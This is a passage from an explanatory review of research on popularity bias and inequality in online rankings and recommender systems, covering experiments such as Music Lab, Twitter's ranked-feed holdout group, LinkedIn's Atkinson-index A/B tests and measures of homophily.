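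People were not randomly assigned to the two versions, which weakens the comparison. Recruitment changed, and women made up 36 per cent of participants in the first version and 74 per cent in the second. A third experiment makes it unlikely that this change in participants explains the rise in inequality. Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 participants who were older, more often male and more international. They had different tastes and listened to about twice as many songs each, yet downloads in their two worlds were about as unequal as in the second version. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had been in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier worlds but came fifth and sixth in the new ones. The new audience therefore changed which songs succeeded but not how concentrated success was, while sorting the list mainly changed the concentration.

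The layout changed along with the order, from a grid that fitted all 48 songs on one screen to a column. The column's obvious top and bottom probably strengthened the position effect.

### Can merit recover?

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) tested whether a false lead in popularity could last indefinitely. The experiment, with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' true popularity ranking, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the overall ranking did not stay inverted, partly because the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

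*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Some people choose what they think is best rather than what is popular, and their choices encourage others to do the same. Suppose that 40 per cent of newcomers pick the better of two songs on merit, and the rest copy a randomly chosen earlier listener. If the better song has only 10 per cent of past choices, the next newcomer picks it with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 46 per cent. Its share rises, which makes later newcomers more likely to pick it, and it eventually becomes the more popular song.

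The recovery depends on the crowd's influence being no more than proportional. If the other 60 per cent all picked whichever song was ahead, the better song would get at most about 40 per cent of new choices and would stay behind. A sorted list can push a market towards this outcome because it gives the leading song the best position, however small its lead.

### Position without popularity counts

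Visitors to Music Lab's sorted worlds might have chosen the top songs because of their position or because the counts showed that other people liked them. Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, separated these explanations by changing the order of a list without showing any counts. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to recommend important stories from a list of 100 science articles. After excluding careless or unmotivated workers, they analysed the votes of 1,518 people.

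Each participant saw the stories in one of five orders:

- **Random:** a new order for each person, which shows how appealing each story is when position averages out.
- **Popularity:** the stories with the most votes first.
- **Activity:** the story with the most recent vote first.
- **Fixed:** the same order for everyone.
- **Reverse:** the fixed order upside down.

A story at the top of the list received about five times as much attention as one lower down. Ordering by popularity made the votes much more unequal than differences in the stories' appeal alone would have, even though participants had no information about earlier votes. After about 50 participants, the order had almost stopped changing, and the stories near the top kept receiving votes.

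The fixed and reverse orders also produced very unequal votes, even though earlier votes did not affect those lists. A high Gini coefficient is therefore not enough to show a rich-get-richer effect, because a position effect alone can produce that inequality.

Popularity ranking differs from other rankings in that early votes decide which stories get the good positions. Lerman and Hogg tested this ranking twice, with different participants starting from the same initial list. The Gini coefficient was the same in both runs, but different stories got the most votes. Among the most appealing quarter of stories, a story's votes in one run had no statistically detectable relationship to its votes in the other.

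Activity ordering gave much more consistent results and only slightly more inequality than random order, because any story that received a vote moved to the top for the next person. But most participants saw fewer than eight of the 20 most appealing stories among their first 20, whereas under popularity ranking most saw at least eight. A popularity ranking can thus help readers find appealing stories even when it treats equally appealing stories very unequally.

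The position effect also appears in working recommender systems. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) analyzed ten million recommendations of related articles to users of a digital library and a reference manager. They shuffled some lists at random and found that an article's place in the list was strongly related to whether people clicked on it.

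### Adding the vote counts

Hogg and Lerman (2014) showed participants how many votes each science story already had in the experiment reported in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*. To separate the effect of these vote counts from other influences, they modelled the chance of a vote as the story's appeal multiplied by the chance that someone looks at its position. For example, if 20 per cent of the people who look at a story vote for it, but only a fifth of participants look at its position, it receives votes from 4 per cent of participants. A story half as appealing receives votes from 10 per cent if everyone looks at it.

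They estimated both parts of the model from the random-order experiment, in which nobody saw vote counts, and compared its predictions with how people voted when the counts were shown. After allowing for appeal and position, stories with vote counts in the top quarter of the range received about twice as many votes as those in the bottom quarter. Appeal and position had larger effects, with corresponding ratios of about three and four.

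The counts changed people's opinions as well as their attention. Participants who opened a story's full text voted for it 50 per cent of the time without counts and 66 per cent of the time with them. Comparing the same stories with and without counts gave a similar result, so the increase was not merely due to people opening better stories. The counts also made the distribution of votes among stories more unequal in both orders that Hogg and Lerman tested, fixed and activity. However, the counts did not detectably weaken the relationship between a story's votes and its appeal. People spent about 20 per cent less time on the task when they saw counts.

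Hogg and Lerman did not combine vote counts with popularity ranking, which gives the stories with the most votes the best positions. If the effects of vote count and position multiplied, a story in the top quarter for both would receive about eight times as many votes as an equally appealing story in the bottom quarter for both. Real platforms often combine the two, and Music Lab's sorted list is the closest of these experiments to that design. According to Lerman and Hogg, a later analysis of the Music Lab data found that a song's position explained much of its short-term popularity.

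### Early success by lot

Other researchers have intervened on existing websites. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes field experiments by Arnout van de Rijt, Soong Moon Kang, Michael Restivo and Akshay Patil on four of them. The researchers gave randomly chosen recipients money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, good ratings on the review site Epinions, awards on Wikipedia or signatures on the petition site Change.org. They compared the recipients' later success with that of similar people or projects that had received nothing.

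Early success generally led to more success, but giving a project twice as much funding did not make it twice as successful afterwards, according to *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a University College London press release. Strict preferential attachment would predict roughly double the later success. The result is closer to the less-than-proportional growth that Su and colleagues found on Twitter.

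The petition experiment was the least conclusive. The researchers added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions. Over the next two weeks, those petitions gained an average of 2.32 signatures and the others 1.74, a difference that was not statistically significant. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues therefore ran a larger test, reported in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016). They wrote 400 similar petitions about economic inequality in the United States and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from real supporters.

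| Signatures at the start | Further signatures, all signers | Further signatures, excluding people who signed several of the petitions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.13 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 4.06 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 4.33 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 4.49 | 0.81 |

The effect was statistically significant only after van de Rijt and colleagues excluded people who had signed more than one of the petitions, including one person who had signed 321. Even then, it took about 150 initial signatures to attract one more, so the advantage would barely compound. The extra 54 signatures on the best-supported petitions attracted about a third of a signature, which would in turn attract only about two thousandths of another.

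The experiment measured only the effect of displayed popularity among strangers, so its small result does not show that popularity ranking is harmless. The petitions had too few signatures to reach the site's homepage or its list of popular petitions, so a larger count could not give them a better position.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, found a larger effect on a news discussion site. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. An artificial positive rating made further positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25 per cent. An artificial negative rating had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected it. The positive effect varied with the topic and with whether the reader and the commenter were friends.

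### Does the advantage compound or fade?

*Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity*, a 2025 paper, reviews the evidence on how such advantages develop. According to the paper, the random gifts on the four websites multiplied the recipients' rate of success by a factor that stayed mostly stable over time. Suppose a project without a gift gains 10 supporters a month and a similar project with one gains 15. After six months they have gained 60 and 90, and after a year 120 and 180. The absolute gap keeps growing, but the ratio stays at 1.5, so the initial advantage neither fades nor leads to one project taking everything.

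In the Music Lab experiments, the Gini coefficients also levelled off well before the end, and Salganik and colleagues did not expect more participants to change them much. Even if each song's share of downloads stays the same, the gap in download counts between popular and unpopular songs grows as more visitors download songs.

These experiments lasted weeks or months, so they provide little direct evidence about whole careers. The 2025 paper also cites a European grant competition that ranked people. Applicants who scored just above the funding line later won about twice as much money in other competitions as those just below it. Applicants so close to the line probably differed little in merit, so the comparison is almost as good as random assignment. But human assessors produced the ranking, and the advantage came from winning a grant rather than from appearing higher in a displayed list.

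### When the smaller class gains

If users look for a particular kind of item, popularity ranking can favour a class because it has few items. Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019), in *The Few-get-richer*, call this the few-get-richer effect. Their model has two classes of items, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news sites. Some visitors prefer one class, some prefer the other, and the rest are indifferent. All are more likely to click on items near the top, and each click can change the order the next visitor sees.

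Suppose there are five items, one in class A and four in class B. Of every 100 visitors, 30 click only on A, 30 click only on B, and 40 have no preference. Each step up the list multiplies an item's chance of a click by 1.5. Even if the A item starts at the bottom, it gets all 30 clicks from the visitors who prefer A. The visitors who prefer B divide their clicks among four items, and the highest of these gets only about 12. The A item soon reaches the top, where it also attracts about 29 of the 40 indifferent visitors, for a total of 59.

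When the numbers are reversed, with four A items and one B item, the B item rises to the top and receives 59 clicks, while the four A items share 41. Class A thus gets more total clicks with one item than with four, although the visitors' preferences have not changed.

Germano and colleagues prove that this happens when the smaller class has fewer than M/(1 + β) items and only a small share of visitors have a preference. M is the total number of items, and β is the factor by which each step up the list multiplies the chance of a click. In the example, the limit is 5/2.5, or two items. In simulations, they found the effect under much broader conditions.

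The result depends on the model's assumption that indifferent visitors are equally drawn to the two classes, so that half of them would choose the single A item even if position had no influence. If they instead considered only position, about 15 of them would choose the A item at the top of the list, bringing its total to 45 clicks. Four A items would together get 55. The single item would still receive far more clicks than any other, but its class would no longer gain from being small.

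To test the prediction, the researchers asked 786 people to choose from a list of 20 pictures of cats and dogs. Participants saw only labelled buttons until they clicked on one. The dog pictures always started at the bottom. For half of the groups, the order stayed fixed, and for the other half the most-clicked pictures moved to the top.

| Dog pictures out of 20 | Share of clicks on dogs, fixed order | Share of clicks on dogs, ordered by popularity |
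|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 71% |
| 8 | 40% | 76% |
| 12 | 37% | 69% |
| 17 | 44% | 53% |

Under popularity ranking, three dog pictures together received a larger share of clicks than 17 did. Each of the three received about 24 per cent of all clicks on average, compared with 3 per cent for each of the 17. Contrary to the prediction, the combined share was slightly higher with eight dog pictures than with three. But by chance, the group that saw eight included more people who preferred dogs. When Germano and colleagues simulated the experiment with the same mix of preferences in every group, the dogs' share fell steadily from 75 per cent with three pictures to 47 per cent with 17.

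The experiment ran each condition only once, with about 100 people, and every click could influence later ones. The difference between 71 and 53 per cent is therefore weaker evidence than the same difference among 200 people choosing independently. Repeating each condition with several separate groups, as Music Lab did, would show how much the result varies by chance.

The few-get-richer effect conflicts with the simple glass-ceiling account, in which the smaller group is disadvantaged because it is small. The two cases differ mainly in how many people prefer the smaller class. In the growth models with homophily, a minority group has few members and therefore few people who favour it. In the example, 30 people wanted the one A item and 30 wanted the four B items, so demand for A was high relative to supply.

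Suppose instead that only 12 visitors preferred A and 48 preferred B, in proportion to the number of A and B items. The A item would get 12 clicks from visitors who preferred A, while the leading B item would get about 20 from those who preferred B. If the indifferent visitors chose by position alone, the B item would stay in first place.

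## Experiments and algorithm changes on working platforms

Some platforms have introduced a ranking or recommendation algorithm, withheld it from some users, or changed it. Studies of these changes come closest to measuring how algorithms affect the prominence of real people, but it is hard to work out what would have happened without the change.

### The launch of Who to Follow

Twitter's launch of Who to Follow in 2010 is useful to researchers because the service reached all users within about a week. Su and colleagues compared the four weeks on either side of the launch. They counted all new links rather than clicks on the box's "Follow" button, because some people who click would have followed the account anyway, and others notice a name in the box but follow it later by another route. The daily average of new links rose by 22 per cent, from about 7.7 million to about 9.5 million.

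To find out who gained, the researchers grouped accounts by how many followers they had 30 days before the launch. Using counts from after the launch would have biased the result, because accounts that gained followers from it would have moved into the more popular groups.

The 50 per cent boost for the largest accounts can be misleading because it is relative to their slow growth before the launch. Accounts with more than a million followers had been growing by about 0.1 per cent a day, and accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers by about 0.3 per cent. An algorithm that recommends people in proportion to their followers adds roughly the same percentage to everyone's count. If it adds 0.05 per cent a day, the large account's growth rises from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent, a 50 per cent increase, while the smaller account's rises from 0.3 to 0.35 per cent, an increase of about 17 per cent. These increases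 are close to the boosts that Su and colleagues observed.

In this example the absolute gap widens faster than before, because an account with a million followers gains 500 extra followers a day while an account with 500 gains one extra follower every four days. But the smaller account still grows faster in percentage terms, and the ratio between the two narrows at almost exactly the same pace as without the algorithm. The launch could therefore have had a clear rich-get-richer effect on new followers and hardly any effect on the Gini coefficient, which stays the same when everyone's count rises by the same percentage. The share of new links going to accounts with more than 10,000 followers did rise, from 25 per cent before the launch to 29 per cent after it.

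Users' own choices added to the effect. The logs from 2010 no longer existed, so Su and colleagues examined recommendations from a week in October 2015. People accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts more than three times as often as the average suggestion. By then Twitter was recommending the largest accounts somewhat less often per follower than other accounts, probably because its engineers had given the largest accounts less weight to make the suggestions more varied.

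The design's main weakness is that everyone received the box at about the same time, so there was no untreated group. Twitter released no other major product in those weeks, and the rise in total links remained after adjusting for user growth and the day of the week. The breakdown by popularity was not adjusted this way. If an unusual number of newcomers joined that August and began by following celebrities, large accounts would have gained most even without the box. Some of the extra links might also have formed later without it.

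An earlier study, described by Su and colleagues, did have comparison groups. Daly, Geyer and Millen divided the users of SocialBlue, IBM's internal social network, into groups of about 600 and gave each group suggestions from only one of four algorithms. Here too, the friend-of-friend algorithm benefited popular users disproportionately.

### Recommended links on Tumblr

When there is no launch to study, researchers can compare the links people form after a recommendation with those they form spontaneously. Aiello and Barbieri (2017), in *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, did this with a sample of almost seven billion links between Tumblr blogs. They counted a link formed from January 2015 onwards as recommended if the user followed the blog shortly after Tumblr suggested it. The median blog that gained a recommended link was about ten times as popular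 as the median blog that gained a spontaneous one. People tend to follow popular blogs first and more obscure ones later, but recommended blogs were also more popular than spontaneously followed blogs at the same stage in that sequence.

Yet the recommendations also made people's choices more varied. Aiello and Barbieri matched users who had joined within 30 days of each other and had started by following the same few blogs in the same order. Across about 25,000 matched groups, users whose next follow was a recommended blog spread their choices more widely than users who chose for themselves. Tumblr reshuffled its suggestions each time a page loaded, which may explain some of the difference.

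The two findings are compatible. If ten people each follow a different famous blog, their choices all differ, but all ten links go to blogs that were already popular. Variety in the choices of similar users is therefore a poor guide to whether attention is becoming more equal overall.

Nobody assigned the recommendations at random, and people who accept them may differ from people who don't. The study also includes Flickr, a photo-sharing site, but Aiello and Barbieri had no data on recommendations there, so the Flickr results describe only how networks grow. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024), an outside audit of Twitter, found that accounts following the site's suggestions followed users who were more popular than those followed by accounts using social endorsements, but no more popular than those followed by a comparison group.

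Users' own choices can also weaken the effect of a change in recommendations. *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (2019) reports a randomised experiment that varied which accounts Twitter suggested to newcomers. The networks of people who followed exactly the 20 suggested accounts differed clearly in structure, but the differences had almost disappeared among people who went on to follow 30 accounts, because they had mixed the suggestions with their own choices. The experiment examined the diversity of people's networks and whether they stayed on Twitter, but did not measure who became popular.

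### Popular people on a dating platform

Popularity has different consequences on a dating site, where each person can answer only a limited number of messages. *Popularity Bias in Online Dating Platforms* (Celdir, Cho and Hwang, 2023) studied a large platform in Asia. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Popularity Matters More than Compatibility on Dating Apps* (2023), the study analysed three months of data on more than 240,000 users and found that the algorithm was significantly more likely to recommend people with higher average attractiveness scores.

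The researchers used a model, without altering the algorithm, to predict what would happen if popular and unpopular users had equal chances of being recommended. They found that the platform would tend to earn much less and produce fewer matches. In the model, popular users attract more likes and messages, and they also increase matches if they do not become too selective. A higher total number of matches could still leave unpopular users with fewer than they would get under equal exposure. Popular people did receive more exposure in the data, which is direct evidence of popularity bias among people. The data do not establish that this exposure made them even more popular.

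### Twitter's users without a ranked feed

In 2016 Twitter began to rank posts in its home timeline by their predicted relevance to each reader. It kept a randomly chosen 1 per cent of users on the old feed, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this holdout group, which included nearly two million daily users, with a 4 per cent sample of the other users. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, and the same authors write for both, so differences in the authors' merit or in who the readers were are unlikely to explain why one group saw an author more often.

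The study's amplification ratio compares how likely the two groups were to see a set of posts. If 6 per cent of readers with the ranked feed and 4 per cent of those with the chronological feed saw a politician's posts, the amplification is 50 per cent. If the two shares are equal, it is zero.

Between April and August 2020, the researchers measured the amplification of 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries. All the major parties reached more people on the ranked feed, some over three times as many. Some individual politicians gained up to 400 per cent, while others lost reach. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party of the right gained more than its counterpart on the left. In Canada, for example, amplification was 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals. But the researchers found no significant relationship between individual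 politicians' amplification and their party.

These results can both be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 people to 200. In the first party, both politicians used to reach the same 100 people and now have separate audiences, so the party's combined reach rises from 100 to 400. In the second, they used to have separate audiences and now reach the same 200 people, so the party's combined reach stays at 200. A study of any other group, such as women or an ethnic minority, would face the same problem, because the group's combined reach can grow even if its members gain no more than anyone else.

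Legislators are prominent, so their gains are compatible with a rich-get-richer effect. However, the ranked feed also included posts from accounts that readers did not follow, which could have raised the reach of many less prominent authors too. Testing for the effect would require amplification figures for authors at every level of popularity.

### Measuring how concentrated attention is

*Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (Lazovich, Belli and colleagues, 2022) applied economists' measures of income inequality to attention on Twitter. The dataset covered more than 100 million authors who had at least one follower and posted in August 2021. The researchers counted each author's views, likes, replies and other responses, and included authors who received none. Retweets and quote tweets, which pass a post on to the reader's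 own followers, were the most unequally distributed.

The researchers also compared parts of the recommendation system and found that suggestions of posts from outside a reader's network were distributed more unequally among authors with fewer followers. This could happen if the suggestions gave a few small accounts a large audience and did nothing for most of the others. A rule that helps small accounts on average can therefore still increase inequality among them.

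Lazovich and colleagues favoured these measures partly because companies often do not know their users' gender or ethnicity, and guessing it carries risks. But such measures, including the Gini coefficient, cannot detect a glass ceiling. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024), another Twitter case study, explores whether reducing inequality between individuals also narrows gaps between groups. That seems plausible for average gaps if a disadvantaged group is concentrated among people who get little attention, but the group's share of those who get the most could stay the same.

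High inequality in one month also reflects the combined effects of the algorithm, the follower network and how often people post. Researchers could use the holdout group to separate these effects, calculating the Gini coefficient of authors' views once from readers with the ranked feed and once from readers with the chronological feed.

However, the comparison would need equally large samples of readers from both groups. Suppose that all authors have the same chance of being seen, and that each gets an average of one view from the 1 per cent holdout group and four from the 4 per cent comparison group. Chance alone would then produce a Gini coefficient of about 0.52 in the holdout group and 0.28 in the comparison group. The holdout group's chronological feed would seem far more unequal even though both feeds treated authors identically.

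*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), an outside audit of Twitter's feeds before the platform became X, found that attention was more centralised in the engagement-based feed than in the chronological one, though Elon Musk's account was probably the main reason for the difference.

### Reading A/B tests for inequality

Platforms usually test a new feature by giving it to a random group of users and comparing their average behaviour with everyone else's. LinkedIn, the professional network, has added a comparison of inequality to these A/B tests. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, explain the method, which uses the Atkinson index. Like the Gini coefficient, the index is zero when everyone has the same amount and rises with inequality. It also has a setting, ε, for how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. For values x and any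 ε other than 1, the formula is:

A = 1 − [mean of x^(1 − ε)]^(1/(1 − ε)) / mean of x

With ε = 0.5, this means taking the square root of each person's value, averaging the roots, squaring the result, dividing by the ordinary mean and subtracting from 1. Suppose a site has ten users and tests two versions of a feature:

| Version | Visits by the ten users | Mean | Atkinson index |
|---|---|---|---|
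| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.28 |

The average square root in version B is 1.2. Its square is 1.44, which is 72 per cent of the mean, so the index is 0.28. An ordinary A/B test would show no difference between the versions. The index implies that someone with this degree of aversion to inequality would value version B's 20 visits the same as 14.4 visits spread equally.

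To choose ε, Saint-Jacques and colleagues ask decision-makers how much they would give up for more equality. In one question, a site is expected to have a million sessions a week, 95 per cent of them from the more active half of its users. Managers state the fewest sessions they would accept in exchange for lowering that share to 70 per cent. A manager whose minimum is about 750,000 has an ε of roughly 0.5.

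An experiment can reduce inequality among its participants but raise it across the site. Suppose a site has 20 members, and 18 of them visit once a month and are not in the experiment. The other two test a new feature. Before the test, one visits 16 times a month and the other 25, and the feature raises the first member's visits to 25. With ε = 0.5, the index for the two participants falls from 0.01 to zero, but for all 20 members it rises from 0.38 to 0.42. LinkedIn therefore estimates the index for the whole membership as well.

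Saint-Jacques and colleagues applied the method to thousands of LinkedIn's experiments over more than a year. Each month, staff reviewed the experiments that affected inequality the most, often unintentionally. Promoting one feature had no average effect on the rest of the site but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled the promotion. Faster pages and better service for slow connections tended to reduce inequality.

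One successful LinkedIn feature alerted job seekers within minutes of a suitable job appearing. It increased engagement more among poorly connected members than among well-connected ones, probably because they were less likely to hear about jobs from contacts. It also spread applications more evenly between job postings. LinkedIn kept the real percentages confidential by multiplying them by a random number before publication, so the published figures show the direction of the effects but not their size.

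Saint-Jacques and colleagues give examples rather than a count, so it is unclear whether LinkedIn's changes made its members more or less equal overall. Most of the examples concern how much members use the site, not how much attention they receive from others, which is harder to measure with an A/B test.

### When one person's ranking affects another's

An ordinary A/B test assumes that a change for one person does not affect anyone else. Ranking violates this assumption because people compete for the same positions and readers. This problem, which statisticians call interference, can make a test exaggerate or hide an effect.

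Suppose 100 equally good creators share 10,000 views, or 100 each. The platform tests a boost that doubles the ranking weight of ten of them. If views are proportional to weight, each boosted creator gets about 182 views and each of the others gets about 91, so the boost appears to double a creator's audience. But the boosted creators' total gain of about 818 views comes entirely from the other 90. When the platform extends the boost to everyone, all the weights double and each creator is back at 100 views.

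Dividing readers instead of creators avoids this mistake, but the two groups can still affect each other. Readers in Twitter's holdout group still saw what other users retweeted. Suppose that without ranking, 100 in every 1,000 readers would see a certain author's posts. Ranking raises this to 300 among readers with the ranked feed, and some of them retweet the author to followers in the holdout group, where 150 in every 1,000 now see the posts. The amplification ratio would be 100 per cent, but the full effect on readers with the ranked feed is 200 per cent. Huszár and colleagues expected that such interference had made their figures too low. Twitter had also used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the algorithm under study kept changing.

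Follower counts also complicate these experiments because readers in both groups contribute to the same count for each account. A follower gained through the ranked feed can attract others through the chronological one. Comparing what the two groups see at a given moment therefore misses much of the advantage that has built up over time. That advantage would remain after the experiment ended, because accounts would keep their extra followers.

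The most reliable solution would be to apply each algorithm to a separate market, as Music Lab did with its eight worlds. Social platforms rarely have such clear divisions, but a country or a language community may be separate enough. A launch to all users, as with Who to Follow, captures the effect on the whole market, including what some accounts lose when others gain, but it leaves researchers without an untreated group for comparison.

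### Changes at X and in Australia in 2026

In July 2026 X changed its algorithm to favour mutual followers, meaning people who follow each other. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, quotes Nikita Bier, the company's head of product, who called the change a small tweak to show people's posts to their mutual followers more often. Bier explained that the algorithm had lacked information about mutual followers, so friends had appeared less often in the replies. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, also describes a boost for replies.

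The change should help small accounts more than large ones. An account with a million followers that follows 500 people can have at most 500 mutual followers, or 0.05 per cent of its audience. An account with 200 followers might follow 150 of them back, so the boost would apply to three quarters of its audience. Bier also hoped that the change would "help clusters form around interests more easily". The effect on minority groups is less clear. In the simulation by Akpinar and Fazelpour, a ranking based on past interactions made it harder for the minority's posts to reach the majority, and a boost for mutual followers could do the same if people mostly follow back members of their own group.

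Mick, a user who read the code X publishes, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the platform also gives some help to accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers. The algorithm can test their new posts by showing them to strangers, at around the sixteenth place in the feed. In late 2026 X restricted this to people who read the post's language. The published code omits some settings, so it is not always possible to tell which parts are active.

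Bier's statement contains no figures, and no study appears to have measured how either change has affected the distribution of attention. Researchers with data on views could compare accounts just below 50,000 followers with accounts just above, which should be similar in most other ways. This would show whether the help works near the cut-off, but not whether it reaches someone with 50 followers. To study the July change, they could compare accounts that have many mutual followers with equally popular accounts that have few, before and after the change.

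A simple before-and-after comparison would be less convincing than it was in 2010, because X now adjusts its algorithm so often. Mick lists five values between August and late 2026 for the penalty on posts that a reader is likely to mark as "not interested".

Australia may provide a larger test. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Australian government was moving ahead with a plan to make algorithmic feeds opt-in, with a chronological feed as the default. The plan was not yet in effect. If it goes ahead, researchers could compare how Australian readers distribute their attention before and after the change, using readers in a similar country such as New Zealand as a control group. They should include the Australians who switch the algorithm back on, because they probably differ from those who keep the default.

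Views by Australian readers would be a better outcome to measure than the follower counts of Australian creators, because those creators also have audiences abroad. Total views also matter. Hutchinson notes that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that engagement falls when feeds are chronological. If Australians read 20 per cent fewer posts, a small account whose share of views rose by 10 per cent would still lose about 12 per cent of its views.

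## Separating the algorithm from homophily, composition and merit

Researchers often have neither a launch date nor a holdout group for the ranking they study. They can still estimate what the ranking would look like if a process other than the algorithm had produced it, and compare that estimate with the observed ranking. Each comparison can rule out one rival explanation, but only under assumptions that need checking.

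### Who could have reached the top

The simplest correction for population composition is to compare the group at the top with the people eligible to join it. Topaz and Sen (2016), in *Gender Representation on Journal Editorial Boards in the Mathematical Sciences*, found that women held 8.9 per cent of 13,067 editorships at 435 journals. They compared this with women's share of tenure-stream posts in American mathematics departments that grant doctorates, which was about 15 per cent. If journals drew editors from that pool at random, women would hold about 1,960 editorships instead of about 1,160. Using women's share of the general population, roughly 50 per cent, as the benchmark would make the shortfall almost seven times as large.

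The pool may be the wrong comparison, because journals probably prefer senior mathematicians, of whom women may make up less than 15 per cent, and they also recruit outside the United States.

A pay gap between men and women that is wider among senior workers may reflect a glass ceiling or differences between cohorts. Morgan (1998), *Glass-Ceiling Effect or Cohort Effect?*, examines this question using engineers' earnings. Suppose that women who entered engineering in the 1950s earn 80 per cent of what men in their cohort earn, those who entered in the 1960s earn 88 per cent, and those who entered in the 1970s earn 95 per cent. If these ratios never change, a survey taken in one year will show a wider gap among older engineers, which could be mistaken for a mid-career ceiling even though the gap has not grown within any cohort. Morgan followed three real cohorts from 1982 to 1989 and found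 that the earnings penalty for being a woman stayed roughly constant within each. The penalty depended on when a woman had entered the profession, according to Deseret News' *Is glass ceiling more a window of opportunity*. Seven years is a small part of a career, so the study could have missed a ceiling that takes longer to appear.

The same correction works for a ranking. For each joining cohort, a researcher multiplies the number of top places the cohort holds by the group's share of that cohort, then adds the results. The total is the number of places the group would hold if its members did as well as others who joined at the same time. Repeating the calculation at several cut-offs is useful because a minority's share can rise before it falls, as Zhang and colleagues found in chat groups.

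The composition of a cohort also changes as its members stop publishing. *The Effect of Gender in the Publication Patterns in Mathematics* (2016) groups authors by the year of their first paper and follows those still publishing five and ten years later. Women stopped publishing at a higher rate than men between those two points. *Mapping the gender attrition gap in academic psychology* (2025) reports a similar gap after controlling for performance, collaboration and institution. Among psychologists who started between 2010 and 2014, women's predicted risk of leaving was about three percentage points higher than men's from the second year to the ninth.

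A researcher therefore has to choose between two benchmarks, a group's share of the people who joined and its share of those who stayed. If some people leave because nobody notices their work, a researcher who uses the share who stayed will count an effect of low visibility as composition. Using the share who joined means attributing departures to the ranking even though they may have had other causes.

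### Homophily after allowing for opportunity

As in the mentor network, a test for homophily compares the share of links that are mixed, meaning they join the two groups, with the share expected by chance. If the minority's share of the population is r, the expected share of mixed links is 2r(1 − r). Replacing r with the minority's share of all link ends allows for differences in degree. In the ten-person network of Avin and colleagues, four people are red and hold 18 of the 48 link ends, so the expected share is 48 per cent based on population and 47 per cent based on link ends. Only 8 of the 24 links, or a third, are mixed.

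Some common measures leave out this baseline. The E-I index only rescales the share of links within groups, so it depends just as heavily on group sizes. Saxena and colleagues list 16 measures, many with known weaknesses. The widely used assortativity coefficient, for example, is badly biased when groups differ in size. An odds ratio avoids the group-size problem but is sensitive to people with no links. Another approach keeps the network fixed and shuffles the group labels many times to show how often chance alone would produce the observed pattern.

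Sajjadi, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi (2024), in *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities*, try to recover people's preferences from the observed links. Their method fixes the number of link ends in each group and counts every way of pairing them. It gives each link within a group the weight h and each link between groups the weight 1 − h, so h = 0.5 means no preference. The method then finds the h that makes the observed number of links between groups most likely, and gives a confidence interval for it.

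For the ten-person network, this formula gives an h of about 0.66, which suggests clear homophily, but ten people are too few to be sure. If h were 0.5, chance would produce eight or fewer mixed links about 14 per cent of the time. In simulated networks, the method recovered the preference that Sajjadi and colleagues had built into them, even when the groups differed in size and activity. Preferential attachment did not distort the estimate, and triadic closure, the tendency to befriend friends' friends, had only a small effect in homophilic networks.

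Holding each group's number of link ends fixed makes it possible to measure a preference in who links to whom, but not a group's loss of popularity. If an algorithm has already halved the number of links a minority receives, the method uses the lower number as its baseline and measures only how those links are distributed between groups.

The measure in Luo, Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy's *Mutual Information Measure for Glass Ceiling Effect in Preferential Attachment Models* (2023) has a similar difficulty. It calculates how much knowing one linked person's group helps predict the other's, once both people's degrees are known. If people of any given degree link without regard to gender, the measure is zero even when women become rarer at higher degrees. It therefore detects dependence between linked people's groups, which is not the same as a glass ceiling.

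### Friends of friends

Triadic closure can be mistaken for homophily, because people who meet through friends may end up with contacts similar to themselves without preferring similar people. It also complicates the study of friend-of-friend recommenders, because they speed up the way people already meet through friends.

Closure, the linking of people who share a contact, can reduce or increase segregation depending on the comparison. Suppose a network has two equally large groups, and two people are three times as likely to be linked if they belong to the same group. A quarter of all links are then mixed, meaning they connect people from different groups. Among unlinked people who share a contact, about 37.5 per cent of pairs are mixed, because two steps lead out of a person's group more often than one. Linking such pairs at random therefore makes the network less segregated than before.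 But it leaves the network more segregated than linking any two strangers at random, which would produce a mixed link about half the time.

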